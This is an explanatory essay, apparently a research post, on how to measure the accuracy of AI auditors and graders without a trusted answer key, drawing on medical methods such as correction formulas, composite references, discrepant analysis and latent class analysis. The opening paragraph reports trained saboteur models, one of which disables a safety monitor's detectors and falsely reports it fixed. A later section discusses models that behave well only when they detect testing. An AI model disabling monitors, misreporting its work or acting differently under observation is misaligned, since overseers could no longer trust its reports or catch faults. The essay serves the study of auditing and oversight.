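In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two innocent models without that training. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled its detectors and reported that the monitor was fixed. A human auditor working from an AI agent's reports classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's overall results exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recognized sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when about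 2,100 transcripts were summarized.

This is a good result on an easy version of the problem, since the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Three saboteurs are also too few to estimate sensitivity well, because an auditor who catches only half of such models would still catch all three one time in eight.

Planted behaviors may also differ from ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planting a behavior changes a small, recognizable part of the model, which could make the behavior easier to find. But planting can also make a behavior harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models with planted decision rules and found that their chat quality scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's. They planted the same rules again with a gentler training method. The models whose general abilities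 improved most were also the ones in which one tool for reading internal activity improved most at recovering the rules. A damaged model can therefore make an auditing tool look worse than it is. Because the bias can go in either direction, an evaluator can't correct for it by assuming the measured success rate is too high.

### From tested questions to untested ones

Chemists have a similar problem when they test a measuring method on samples spiked with a known amount of a substance. If they add 10 micrograms of a pesticide to clean lettuce and measure 9, the method has recovered 90%. But it may recover less of a pesticide that the lettuce absorbed while growing, because absorbed pesticide is harder to extract.

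Test results also depend on how much is planted. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* discusses an experiment in which volunteers took known doses of drugs and police examiners tried to detect the effects. The examiners were less accurate at lower doses, but the experiment's main figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription. An audit of a model that sabotages work openly likewise tests auditors on an easy case.

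Medical researchers call this kind of distortion spectrum bias. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* credits its first description to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed in 1978 that a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients. Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cases of a disease and 50% of early ones. In a study of 90 advanced cases and 10 early ones, its sensitivity is about 91%. In a clinic where 30% of cases are advanced and the rest are early, it is about 64%. Specificity can also fall if the study compares patients with healthy volunteers but the clinic has to distinguish patients from people with similar illnesses.

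The 91% is correct for the patients in the study, but it is a mistake to expect the same figure elsewhere. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* therefore uses the term "spectrum effect" for the variation itself. Doctors who know the test's sensitivity for early and advanced cases can recalculate the figure for their own patients, as in the example. Evaluators can't do this for questions without verifiable answers, because a test that needs an answer key can't include such questions.

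Choosing questions with agreed answers can make the problem worse. To illustrate spectrum bias, *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* removes 241 borderline blood samples from a study of COVID-19 antibody tests, leaving 615 clear-cut ones. Benchmark builders do much the same when they discard questions that experts disagree on.

Evidence is mixed on whether success on easy questions carries over to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that models given third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as models given college examples. But in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), models trained on easy chess puzzles did no better on hard puzzles than models without that training. Both studies used hard questions with known answers, so neither directly covers questions that nobody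 can answer.

Evaluators can still check how a panel's accuracy changes as questions get harder. If the panel is right on 95% of easy questions, 85% of harder ones and 70% of the hardest, evaluators shouldn't expect it to be right on 90% of disputed philosophical arguments. They can also score the panel's verdicts on open questions that are later settled, though verification bias is a risk here too, since the questions that get settled may be easier than those that stay open.

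### Rival hypotheses that predict the same behavior

Audits and honesty tests face a further difficulty if a model can tell when someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that such tests may be unable to distinguish an aligned model from a misaligned one. The proof assumes that the tests cover only some of the situations a model could meet, that the model can respond to signs that it is being tested, and that two hypotheses about the model predict the same behavior in every test but different behavior elsewhere. Any set of test results is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so no analysis of the results can favor one over the other.

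One simulation compares two programs that have to cross a grid without falling into lava. One is always careful. The other is careful when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes risky shortcuts. All the test grids have guardrails, and over 100,000 runs the careful program fails 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. When only half the grids have guardrails, the careful program fails 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%.

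Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to give one label when its instructions signaled a test and another when they signaled real use. The model was right every time with the original wording but only 15.9% of the time with paraphrases, often because it gave no valid label. So training can produce this kind of switching, though in this case rewording the test disrupted it.

The proof relies mainly on the third assumption, that a misaligned model could pass every test. This assumption does not specify how likely training is to produce such a model. Behavioral tests can still be informative. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 60% chance of being aligned, a 30% chance of being carelessly misaligned and a 10% chance of being misaligned but able to pass every test. If tests catch 90% of carelessly misaligned models and never fail an aligned one, passing raises the probability that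 the model is aligned to 82%. It also raises the probability that the model is misaligned but able to pass every test, from 10% to 14%. Alignment remains six times as likely as this kind of misalignment, and more tests of the same sort will not change that ratio. People who think training rarely produces models that are misaligned but pass every test can therefore accept the theorem and still put considerable trust in behavioral tests.

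Making tests more realistic also helps, because a model can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it can tell them from real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on that difference from how much information the signs of testing carry. For example, if tests and real use were equally common and a model could guess correctly at most 55% of the time, the rate of any behavior could differ between them by at most 10 percentage points. A system that caused a disaster in one real use out of a thousand could still be within that limit.

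Santos-Grueiro argues that ruling out the remaining hypotheses requires evidence from inside the model. Tools for getting such evidence are still unreliable. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, these tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models but lowered it by about 4 points on the hardest. As a next step, Treutlein and colleagues suggest training saboteurs that behave well whenever they detect a test. Auditing games could then show whether better tools can expose them.

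## Correction formulas, composite references and re-checked disagreements

Withheld and planted answers test a substitute on questions whose answers somebody knows. Medical researchers often have only imperfect tests and have developed statistical methods for working with them. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reviewed 209 articles on these methods and sorted the methods into four groups.

The largest family, with 51 methods, is for studies in which a gold standard exists but only some patients receive it. Researchers can give more weight to the patients who received it in groups where few did. In the earlier example of verification bias, only a tenth of the patients with a negative test had a biopsy. Counting each of those biopsied patients ten times corrects the test's sensitivity from an apparent 98% to the true 80%, and its specificity from 47% to 90%.

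The other families don't need a gold standard. Correction methods adjust a test's results for the reference's known error rates. Another family combines several imperfect tests through panel diagnosis, composite references, discrepant analysis or latent class analysis. The last family is a mixed group that includes reporting how often two tests agree, which is too weak to use alone, according to the review. The review found published clinical uses for only a few of the methods, perhaps because many are complicated and their inventors are mathematicians, whose work doctors seldom read.

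### Correcting for known error rates

When a grader marks a model's answers, it passes most of the correct ones and some of the wrong ones. If *p* is the true share of correct answers, and Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, then:

```
observed pass rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

p = (observed pass rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)
```

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 70% of a model's answers. The true share of correct answers is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 66.7%. If there are 300 answers, 200 are correct, and the grader passes 180 of those and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, for a total of 210, or 70%.

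The correction is small here because the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but they wouldn't for a weaker model. If only 20% of a model's answers were correct, the same grader would pass 42% of the model's answers. The uncorrected scores would then show a gap of 28 points between the two models, when the true gap is 47 points.

The formula also magnifies errors in the pass rate. Dividing by 0.6 turns an error of 1 point in the pass rate into an error of 1.7 points in the result, and a grader closer to guessing would magnify errors more because its divisor would be smaller. Errors in the estimate of the grader's accuracy also change the result. If its specificity were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the corrected share would be 60%, and if it were 0.8, the share would be 71%.

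Researchers can correct a new test's sensitivity and specificity in a similar way. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared three sets of formulas, by Gart and Buck, by Staquet and colleagues, and by Brenner. The first two turn out to be algebraically equivalent. In Staquet's version, with *N* people in the study:

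```
corrected sensitivity =

  SpR × (positive on new test) − (positive on new test, negative on reference)
  ----------------------------------------------------------------------------
              (positive on reference) − N × (1 − SpR)

corrected specificity =

  SeR × (negative on new test) − (negative on new test, positive on reference)
  ----------------------------------------------------------------------------
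              N × SeR − (positive on reference)
```

In the melioidosis example, the reference's sensitivity of 60% made the new test look only 69% specific. The formula gives (0.6 × 1,000 − 30) / (2,000 × 0.6 − 600) = 570/600, or 95%, which is the test's true specificity.

Brenner's formulas work less well than Staquet's. They have the same form as Sherwin's formulas for apparent accuracy but use the observed figures in place of the true ones, so they distort the results a second time. In a study of a cell test for precancerous changes in people with HIV, the reference was a biopsy with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%. The test's uncorrected sensitivity was 65%, which Staquet's formula raises to 89% and Brenner's lowers to 50%. In simulations with independent errors, Staquet's estimates were close to the truth, while Brenner's were less accurate than the uncorrected figures.

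All of these formulas fail when the test and the reference share errors. In the earlier typhoid example, the new test tended to miss the same patients as the reference, so its sensitivity appeared to be 96% instead of the true 80%. Staquet's formula leaves the sensitivity at 96% and puts the specificity at 94% instead of the true 90%, so both corrected figures are too high.

Sometimes the result is obviously wrong. For one dental dataset the method estimated that 120% of the teeth had early decay, and for another it gave two devices sensitivities of 104% and 109%. Shared errors can cause such figures, but so can chance when a condition is very rare or very common. When a result is plausible, like the 96% and 94% above, readers can't tell from the figures alone whether it is wrong.

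Even a correct formula can give a less precise estimate than comparison with a gold standard. Habibzadeh (2022), in *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test*, works through a hypothetical study of 600 people in which the reference has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The new test's corrected sensitivity is 95%, with a margin of error from 77% to 100%. Comparing the test with a gold standard in only 400 people would have narrowed the margin to 90% to 100%.

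For an evaluator of AI models, the main obstacle is finding the reference's error rates. If the questions have no verifiable answers, the evaluator would have to estimate those rates from questions with known answers, which reintroduces spectrum bias.

### Composite references

A composite reference combines several imperfect tests under a rule fixed in advance. Researchers leave out the test they are evaluating, to avoid incorporation bias. With two tests, they can count a patient as having the disease if either test is positive, or only if both are. If each test has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95, and their errors are independent, the two rules give:

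| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Either test positive | 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 |
| Both tests positive | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.998 |

Which rule is better depends partly on prevalence. If 100 people in 1,000 have the disease, the "either" rule finds 91 of them but also marks about 88 healthy people as sick, so nearly half of its positives are wrong. The "both" rule finds only 49 but marks only about 2 healthy people as sick. If the two tests always missed the same patients, the "either" rule would catch no more cases than one test alone.

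*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* recommends a composite reference for typhoid because blood culture, the usual reference, misses about half of the cases. In its constructed example, a patient counts as having typhoid if they have a fever and test positive on either blood culture or a second test that is 85% sensitive and 85% specific. Requiring fever lowers the composite's sensitivity to 74% and raises its specificity to 88%. The table shows how a new test with a true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% would appear when 20% of patients have typhoid. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

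| Reference | All errors independent | New test correlated with culture (0.4) | New test correlated with second test (0.4) | New test correlated with second test (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood culture | 80% / 82% | 96% / 84% | – | – |
| Second test | 51% / 87% | – | 67% / 94% | 79% / 98% |
| Composite | 53% / 85% | 53% / 85% | 66% / 89% | 75% / 93% |

When errors are independent, the new test looks much less sensitive against the composite than against blood culture, even though the composite catches more cases. This is because 39% of the people the composite marks positive don't have typhoid, and the new test correctly marks most of them negative. The composite does protect against errors the new test shares with culture, since apparent sensitivity stays at 53% instead of rising to 96%. The composite comes closest to the truth in the last column, but only because its false positives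 lower the apparent sensitivity while the errors the new test shares with the second test raise it. A researcher who didn't know how the tests' errors were correlated couldn't tell which column applied.

The meta-analysis also found that about 20 typhoid studies had used composites, but no two had used the same one, so their results are hard to compare. It therefore argues that all typhoid researchers should agree on one composite, even an imperfect one.

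An evaluator could build a composite reference for alignment by combining an expert panel's judgments with later outcomes. For example, an evaluator might test an AI auditor on 100 deployed systems. Before deployment, a panel judges 20 of them misaligned. Over the next year, 10 systems cause a serious incident, including 5 of those 20. If either condition is enough to count a system as misaligned, 25 systems qualify, and if both are required, 5 do. The auditor flags all 5 systems that meet both conditions, 12 of the 15 that meet only the panel condition, 1 of the 5 that meet only the incident condition, and 4 of the remaining 75. It therefore has 72% sensitivity and 95% specificity under the "either" rule, and 100% sensitivity and 82% specificity under the "both" rule.

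The auditor is the same in both cases, but the two rules define misalignment differently. The "either" rule includes harmless systems that looked suspicious and aligned systems that had accidents. The "both" rule includes only misalignment that experts could recognize and that had a chance to do harm within a year. Neither rule would count a scheming system as misaligned if it fooled the panel and waited out the year. In practice, developers would probably not deploy a system the panel had judged misaligned, so it would have no outcome and the "both" rule could not be applied to it.

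### Re-checking only the disagreements

Discrepant analysis is meant to improve an imperfect reference with little extra testing. Researchers compare a new test with the reference and send only the cases where the two disagree to a further test, whose result is final. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that methodologists generally advise against this because the results are biased.

Re-checking only the questions where a model disagrees with the answer key can leave the model's score too high. Suppose a model matches the key on 85 of 100 questions, but on 3 of those both give the same wrong answer. An expert re-checks the 15 mismatches and finds that the model was right and the key wrong on 6. The model's score rises from 85 to 91, although it answered only 88 questions correctly (82 plus 6), because the re-check didn't cover the 3 shared mistakes.

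The procedure can even reward guessing. If a key for 100 yes-or-no questions is right on 90 of them, someone who flips a coin will match it on about 50, including about 5 where both are wrong. Re-checking the 50 or so mismatches will show that the coin was right on about 5. The guesser's score then rises to about 55, although about half of the answers are wrong.

Disagreements alone can show which of two tests is better, so Glasziou and colleagues' fair umpire needs to be applied only to those cases. If the key is right on the other 9 mismatches in the first example, it is right on 3 more questions than the model. Mistakes the two share don't change that difference, because they lower both totals equally. Discrepant analysis goes wrong when researchers use the disputed cases to estimate the model's overall accuracy.

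Emery Cooper did a partial re-check of this kind when she looked again at the LMCA ratings where the strongest models disagreed with her. Any mistake she shared with the models would not have shown up as a disagreement.

### TheoPhysEval and Humanity's Last Exam

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems contributed by specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Astra's answers to those problems all agreed with the corrected solutions.

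Re-checking those answers was right, and the bias is probably small. The answers are numbers that nobody could guess, so two unrelated mistakes would hardly ever match. If Astra is as accurate as it seems, nearly all of the specialists' independent errors would have shown up as disagreements. The remaining risk is that a specialist and Astra made the same error for the same reason. Many contributors adapted a calculation from a published paper, so they and Astra could have taken the same faulty formula from it. Some also used AI tools to solve their problems, and those tools could make the same mistakes as Astra. If 3 of the 49 matching answers were shared errors, Astra's true score would be 92% instead of 98%, which would still be impressive.

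On two problems whose wording didn't specify a convention, Chandra and colleagues also adjusted the key to accept the conventions the agents had used. This is fair to the agents, but like the other corrections, it can raise scores but not lower them.

The bias could be larger in audits of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE's physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after an expert audit. To save time, the auditors looked only at questions where all the model's attempts in a separate run had been marked wrong. The corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. The model's average number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91, so the whole increase comes from the shorter list.

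Auditors can reasonably leave out defective questions, but if they look for defects only where a model fails, the defective questions on which it happened to match the key stay in and count in its favor. The same paper has better evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, where the auditors did not check only the model's failures. They repaired 29 problems and dropped only one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. So the paper's broader conclusion, that flawed benchmarks had made models look much worse at physics than they are, does not depend on the HLE figure.

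Other auditors of HLE chose questions regardless of whether a model had failed them. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and AI models to review the whole benchmark. They accepted 668 questions as they were, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores.

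Models originally scored 8% to 20% on the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed, and 43% to 52% after the changes. Some of the original matches were probably mistakes that the model shared with the answer key, which an audit of mismatches alone would have missed.

The estimated share of bad answers also depends on the auditors' rule, as with any composite. The company FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in the benchmark's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The figure is 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer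 as disputed.

### Re-checking some of the agreements

Evaluators can remove most of the bias by also re-checking a random sample of the answers that match the key. In a version of the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the model matches the key on 850. The evaluator re-checks the 150 mismatches and finds that the model was right on 60, which brings its score to 91%. The evaluator then re-checks a random 170 of the 850 matches and finds that 6 are wrong. Since the sample is a fifth of the matches, the evaluator estimates that 30 are wrong in total and lowers the score to 88%. The same weighting corrects for missing biopsies. This method requires 320 re-checks instead of 1,000, but the result is less certain, and the true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 90%.

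People who re-check answers should not see the answer key, which is easy to hide from them. Yeadon and colleagues asked AI models to look for errors in worked solutions to physics problems, and sometimes told them that a solution's wrong final answer was known to be correct. When told this, the models reported an error 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. Human experts may be less easily swayed than the models.

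*HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the decisions of particular characters. Its builders sampled 176 questions evenly across characters and stages of life, and three experts who had not seen the answer key chose the most likely answer to each. All three agreed with the key on 157 questions, and two of the three agreed with it on the other 19. A fourth expert compared the key with the alternatives on those 19 and upheld it each time. If these verdicts are right, the sample contains no errors, which suggests that at most about 2% of the whole key is wrong.

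Sampling the agreements helps only if the person re-checking them can recognize a mistake that the model and the key both made, and that condition is hard to meet on questions without verifiable answers. A physicist can redo the calculation, but someone re-checking a philosophical argument may share the original raters' assumptions and approve the same mistakes. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say that even in medicine, more research is needed on whether sampling agreements removes enough of the bias. If philosophers from another tradition re-rate LMCA's arguments, their sample should therefore include many arguments on which Cooper and the best models agree.

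## Latent class analysis: estimating accuracy when no test is trusted

Latent class analysis estimates the accuracy of several tests from their pattern of agreement, even if nobody knows the truth about any case. Re-checking answers, by contrast, works only if someone can recognize a mistake.

Suppose three graders read the same 1,000 arguments and flag those they consider unsound. Grader A flags 260 and grader B flags 320. If their flags were unrelated, they would both flag about 83 arguments (26% of 320), but they both flag 160. If the graders make their mistakes independently, this excess can only arise because some of the arguments are unsound and both graders can partly tell which. More accurate graders would produce a larger excess.

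To turn this into estimates, statisticians assume that each case belongs to one of two hidden ("latent") classes, here sound and unsound. Any pattern of flags can come from either class, so its probability is a sum of two terms. With *p* for the share of unsound arguments, Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and independent errors:

```
P(A and B flag an argument, C does not) =

    p × SeA × SeB × (1 − SeC)
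  + (1 − p) × (1 − SpA) × (1 − SpB) × SpC
```

The other patterns have similar formulas. The analysis looks for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce how often each pattern occurs.

### Counting facts and unknowns

Two graders can produce four patterns: both flag an argument, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The shares of arguments in the four patterns add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. But there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence), so many combinations of values fit the data equally well.

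In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that using the same two tests in two populations avoids this problem. The second population adds three facts but only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are six facts and six unknowns. The two prevalences must differ, and each test must be equally accurate in both populations. Spectrum effects often violate the second condition.

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair applied this method to American criminal trials from the 1950s. They had both the jury's verdict and the judge's own view for 411 trials, with burglary and car theft cases as the two populations. They estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges would have acquitted 1%. They also estimated that judges would convict 0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was 40 percentage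 points, which made that estimate almost worthless. The data provided six facts, which were enough to solve for the six unknowns but not to estimate all of them precisely.

With three tests, one population is enough, because the eight possible patterns of results give seven independent proportions, and there are seven unknowns (the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity). *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* shows that three results from the same test on each person can also be enough. But if the test repeats the same mistake on the same person, it violates the independence assumption and will look more accurate than it is.

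### Solving for three graders

The solution is easiest to follow with a single measure of accuracy, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 0 for a grader who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The covariance of two graders is the share of arguments that both flag, minus the share that both would flag if their flags were unrelated. With independent errors, the formulas for the patterns give:

```
covariance of A and B = p × (1 − p) × JA × JB
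```

The other two pairs have the same formula. Multiplying A's two covariances and dividing by the third makes B's and C's accuracy cancel out:

```
cov(A,B) × cov(A,C) / cov(B,C) = p × (1 − p) × JA²
```

So once we know the prevalence, we know JA. The prevalence comes from the share of arguments that all three flag. Write *f* for the share flagged by the graders named after it:

```
M = fABC − fAB × fC − fAC × fB − fBC × fA + 2 × fA × fB × fC

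V = M / √( cov(A,B) × cov(A,C) × cov(B,C) )

p = ½ × ( 1 − V / √(V² + 4) )
```

Pepe and Janes (2005) derived equivalent formulas in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* because they thought researchers were trusting the method without seeing how it turned data into estimates.

In the example, suppose grader C flags 300 arguments. A and C both flag 142, B and C both flag 144, and all three flag 104. The covariances are 0.0768 for A and B, 0.064 for A and C, and 0.048 for B and C. V is then 1.5, so the prevalence is 20%. JA² is 0.1024 / 0.16 = 0.64, so JA is 0.8. A's sensitivity is 0.26 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 90%, and its specificity is 1 − (0.26 − 0.2 × 0.8), also 90%. The same steps give B a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and C a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%.

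Researchers usually compute the estimates by repeated approximation, a method Dawid and Skene applied to observers' error rates in 1979. The program starts with guesses about how likely each argument is to be unsound and uses them to estimate each grader's accuracy. It then uses the accuracies to improve those guesses, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Latent class analysis also estimates the probability that each argument is unsound, which can be better than a majority vote. B and C both flag 40 arguments that A does not. A majority vote would call all 40 unsound, but only about 11 of them are, because A is more accurate than the other two.

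The formulas can't determine which hidden class is which. The same data would arise if 80% of the arguments were unsound and A had a sensitivity and specificity of 10%. Statisticians call this the label-switching problem, and they usually solve it by assuming that the tests are better than guessing. If most of the graders did worse than guessing, the analysis would count their mistakes as correct answers.

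### When two graders share errors

Suppose the three graders are exactly as accurate as before, but B and C tend to make the same mistakes. They now both flag 204 arguments instead of 144, and all three graders flag about 120. An analyst who assumes independent errors would get these estimates, with sensitivity first and specificity second:

| Grader | True accuracy | Estimate if B and C share errors |
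|---|---|---|
| A | 90% / 90% | 61% / 87% |
| B | 80% / 80% | 90% / 90% |
| C | 70% / 80% | 79% / 89% |

Grader A, the best of the three, now looks like the worst, because the analysis treats all the agreement between B and C as evidence that both are accurate and lowers its estimate of A's accuracy when A disagrees with them. The estimated prevalence also rises from 20% to 28%. The analyst couldn't detect the error from the data, because with seven facts and seven unknowns the wrong model fits perfectly.

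Pepe and Janes show a similar failure in real data from 666 people who took three hearing tests and whose true condition was known. Without the known answers, latent class analysis estimated the tests' sensitivities at 84%, 76% and 90%, but the true figures were 66%, 63% and 75%. It also overestimated all three specificities, by 22 to 27 percentage points. For people who tested positive on all three tests, it estimated a 99% chance of hearing impairment, but only 63% of them had it.

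### The melioidosis study

With more than three tests, the data provide more facts than the model has unknowns, so researchers can at least check whether the model fits. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues used such a model to estimate how often bacterial culture misses melioidosis. They reanalyzed data on 320 patients with a fever and suspected melioidosis at a hospital in northeast Thailand. Each patient had five tests: a culture, in which a lab tries to grow the bacterium from blood and other samples, and four blood tests for antibodies against it.

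Culture was positive for 119 patients, or 37%. The researchers assumed that culture never gives a false positive, because the bacterium doesn't normally live in healthy people. This assumption left 10 unknowns to estimate. Five tests can produce 32 patterns of results, and the frequencies of those patterns provide 31 independent values for the estimate.

Their first model assumed all errors were independent. It predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 69 did. They simulated the study 20,000 times under this model and rejected it because only 298 simulations had 69 or more such patients.

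The final model allowed the four antibody tests to share errors in infected patients. This is biologically plausible, since a patient who produces few antibodies could test negative on all four. In about 24% of simulations under this model, at least 69 patients tested positive on every test.

In this model, culture detects only 60.2% of infections, with a plausible range of 52% to 69%. The estimated share of patients with melioidosis is 62%, up from 37% when culture was the reference. The estimated specificity of one antibody test, the ELISA, rises from 73% to 98%, because most of its apparent false positives turn out to be infections that culture missed. The estimated share of positive ELISA results that are correct also rises, from 65% to 98%, which would make the test useful for confirming the disease.

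Limmathurotsakul and colleagues then compared the estimated prevalence with what happened to the patients. Besides the 119 confirmed cases, 34 patients probably had melioidosis, and for nearly all of them the evidence was an ultrasound showing typical abscesses in the liver or spleen. Another 83 possibly had it: 63 improved on drugs that treat melioidosis, and 20 died before anyone could tell whether treatment was working. The other 84 had a different diagnosis or recovered without such drugs. The true prevalence was therefore probably between 48% and 74%, a range that includes the model's estimate of 62%.

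This is good evidence that culture misses many infections, but a weak test of the model. If culture has no false positives, a prevalence between 48% and 74% is consistent with any sensitivity from 50% to 78%. The rejected model would also have passed, because its prevalence estimate of 61% falls within that range.

### Different models, similar fit

In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) returned to the melioidosis data and added a model in which the antibody tests share errors among both infected and uninfected patients. For example, an uninfected person might test positive on several antibody tests because of an earlier exposure to the bacterium. The table compares this model with three from the original study. IgG is another antibody test.

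| Who has shared errors | Culture sensitivity | ELISA specificity | IgG specificity | Predicted positive on all tests (actual: 69) | Predicted negative on all tests (actual: 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% | 97% | 76% | 49 | 55 |
| Infected patients | 60% | 97% | 74% | 63 | 50 |
| Uninfected patients | 74% | 88% | 62% | 49 | 62 |
| Both groups | 67% | 95% | 65% | 65 | 58 |

The model with shared errors in both groups predicted the data best, but the two models with shared errors in only one group did almost as well. The three models estimated culture's sensitivity at 60%, 67% and 74%. The patients' later health is consistent with all three estimates, so it doesn't show which is right. Every model implies that culture misses many infections, but the figure of 60.2% is much less certain than its published range suggests.

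According to a summary by the National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd's *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004) showed that the estimates depend on which tests the model allows to share errors and how, but that it is "generally nearly impossible" to tell the competing models apart. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, adds that this is typically very difficult with ten or fewer tests, and few studies use more.

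The usual checks for where the independence model fits badly don't reliably find shared errors either, according to two studies cited in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own simulations, models that included the correct pairs of related tests were much more accurate than models that assumed independence. Models that included every possible pair and shrank the unimportant ones toward zero gave reasonable results when errors were shared in only one of the two classes, but often failed to converge when the patterns were more complicated.

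Other simulations show how much a wrong assumption can distort a model's estimates. For each of several patterns of shared errors, Keddie and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 patients, half of them infected. One test resembled culture and the other four resembled antibody tests. When the antibody tests shared errors among infected patients but the model assumed independence, the model's 95% range for culture's specificity contained the true value only 8% of the time. Treating culture as perfect was worse still, making the antibody tests look 10 to 20 percentage points less specific than they were under every pattern of errors. Using a latent class model with a doubtful assumption can therefore be better than trusting a bad reference.

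Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers aren't sure there are any, since this reduces precision only slightly. The choice of model also matters. The melioidosis studies used a latent trait model, which attributes all the shared errors in a group to one hidden characteristic of the patient, such as the severity of the infection. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a more flexible model that gives each pair of tests its own correlation.

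In one of their simulations, some pairs of tests were closely related and others hardly at all. With 300 patients, the latent trait model's combined error in sensitivity and specificity was 11 to 12 percentage points, about the same as assuming independence. With 3,000 patients, the error from assuming independence fell to 9 points, but the latent trait model's rose to 13 to 14 because the extra data tied its estimates more tightly to the wrong pattern of shared errors. The best versions of the flexible model had an error of 4 to 5 points, but they relied on restrictions the researchers had placed on the correlations in advance.

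The safest way to choose a model is to use knowledge of how the tests work. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, analyzed five tests for *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes diarrhea, in 623 patients. Three of the tests detect the bacterium's proteins in similar ways, so the researchers used a model that let those three share errors. This model fitted better than one that assumed independent errors or one that gave all five tests a common source of error, and leaving out any one of the three tests hardly changed the results. However, some of their checks found unexplained agreement between two pairs of tests.

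Another remedy is to establish the truth for some cases. In follow-up work, Albert and Dodd found that verifying even a small percentage of cases with a gold standard, such as an expensive biopsy, made the estimates insensitive to the assumed pattern of shared errors. For arguments that nobody can verify, spectrum bias is again the obstacle, since the errors graders share on arguments with known answers may differ from those they share on unverifiable ones.

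### What the hidden class is

Latent class analysis divides the cases into the two hidden groups that best explain why the tests agree, and researchers then have to decide what to call them. Even a model with the right pattern of shared errors estimates accuracy with respect to these groups, which may not match what the researchers wanted to measure.

Spencer gives an example from a survey in which 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade there. The researchers could compare the answers with official records. Latent class analysis estimated that the first question missed 2% of the people who had received a D or an F, and that the third missed 1%. The records showed that they missed 26% and 25%. People who had forgotten a bad grade, or didn't want to admit it, tended to give the same wrong answer to more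 than one question, so the hidden class was closer to people who would report a bad grade than to people who had received one.

Mistakes of this kind usually make tests look too good. Spencer builds on a result from Uebersax about tests that are better than guessing and whose results are affected by the truth only through the hidden class. The true error rates of such tests are at least as high as their error rates measured against the hidden class. In the survey, a question can be very good at finding people who will report a bad grade and still miss everyone who got one but won't report it.

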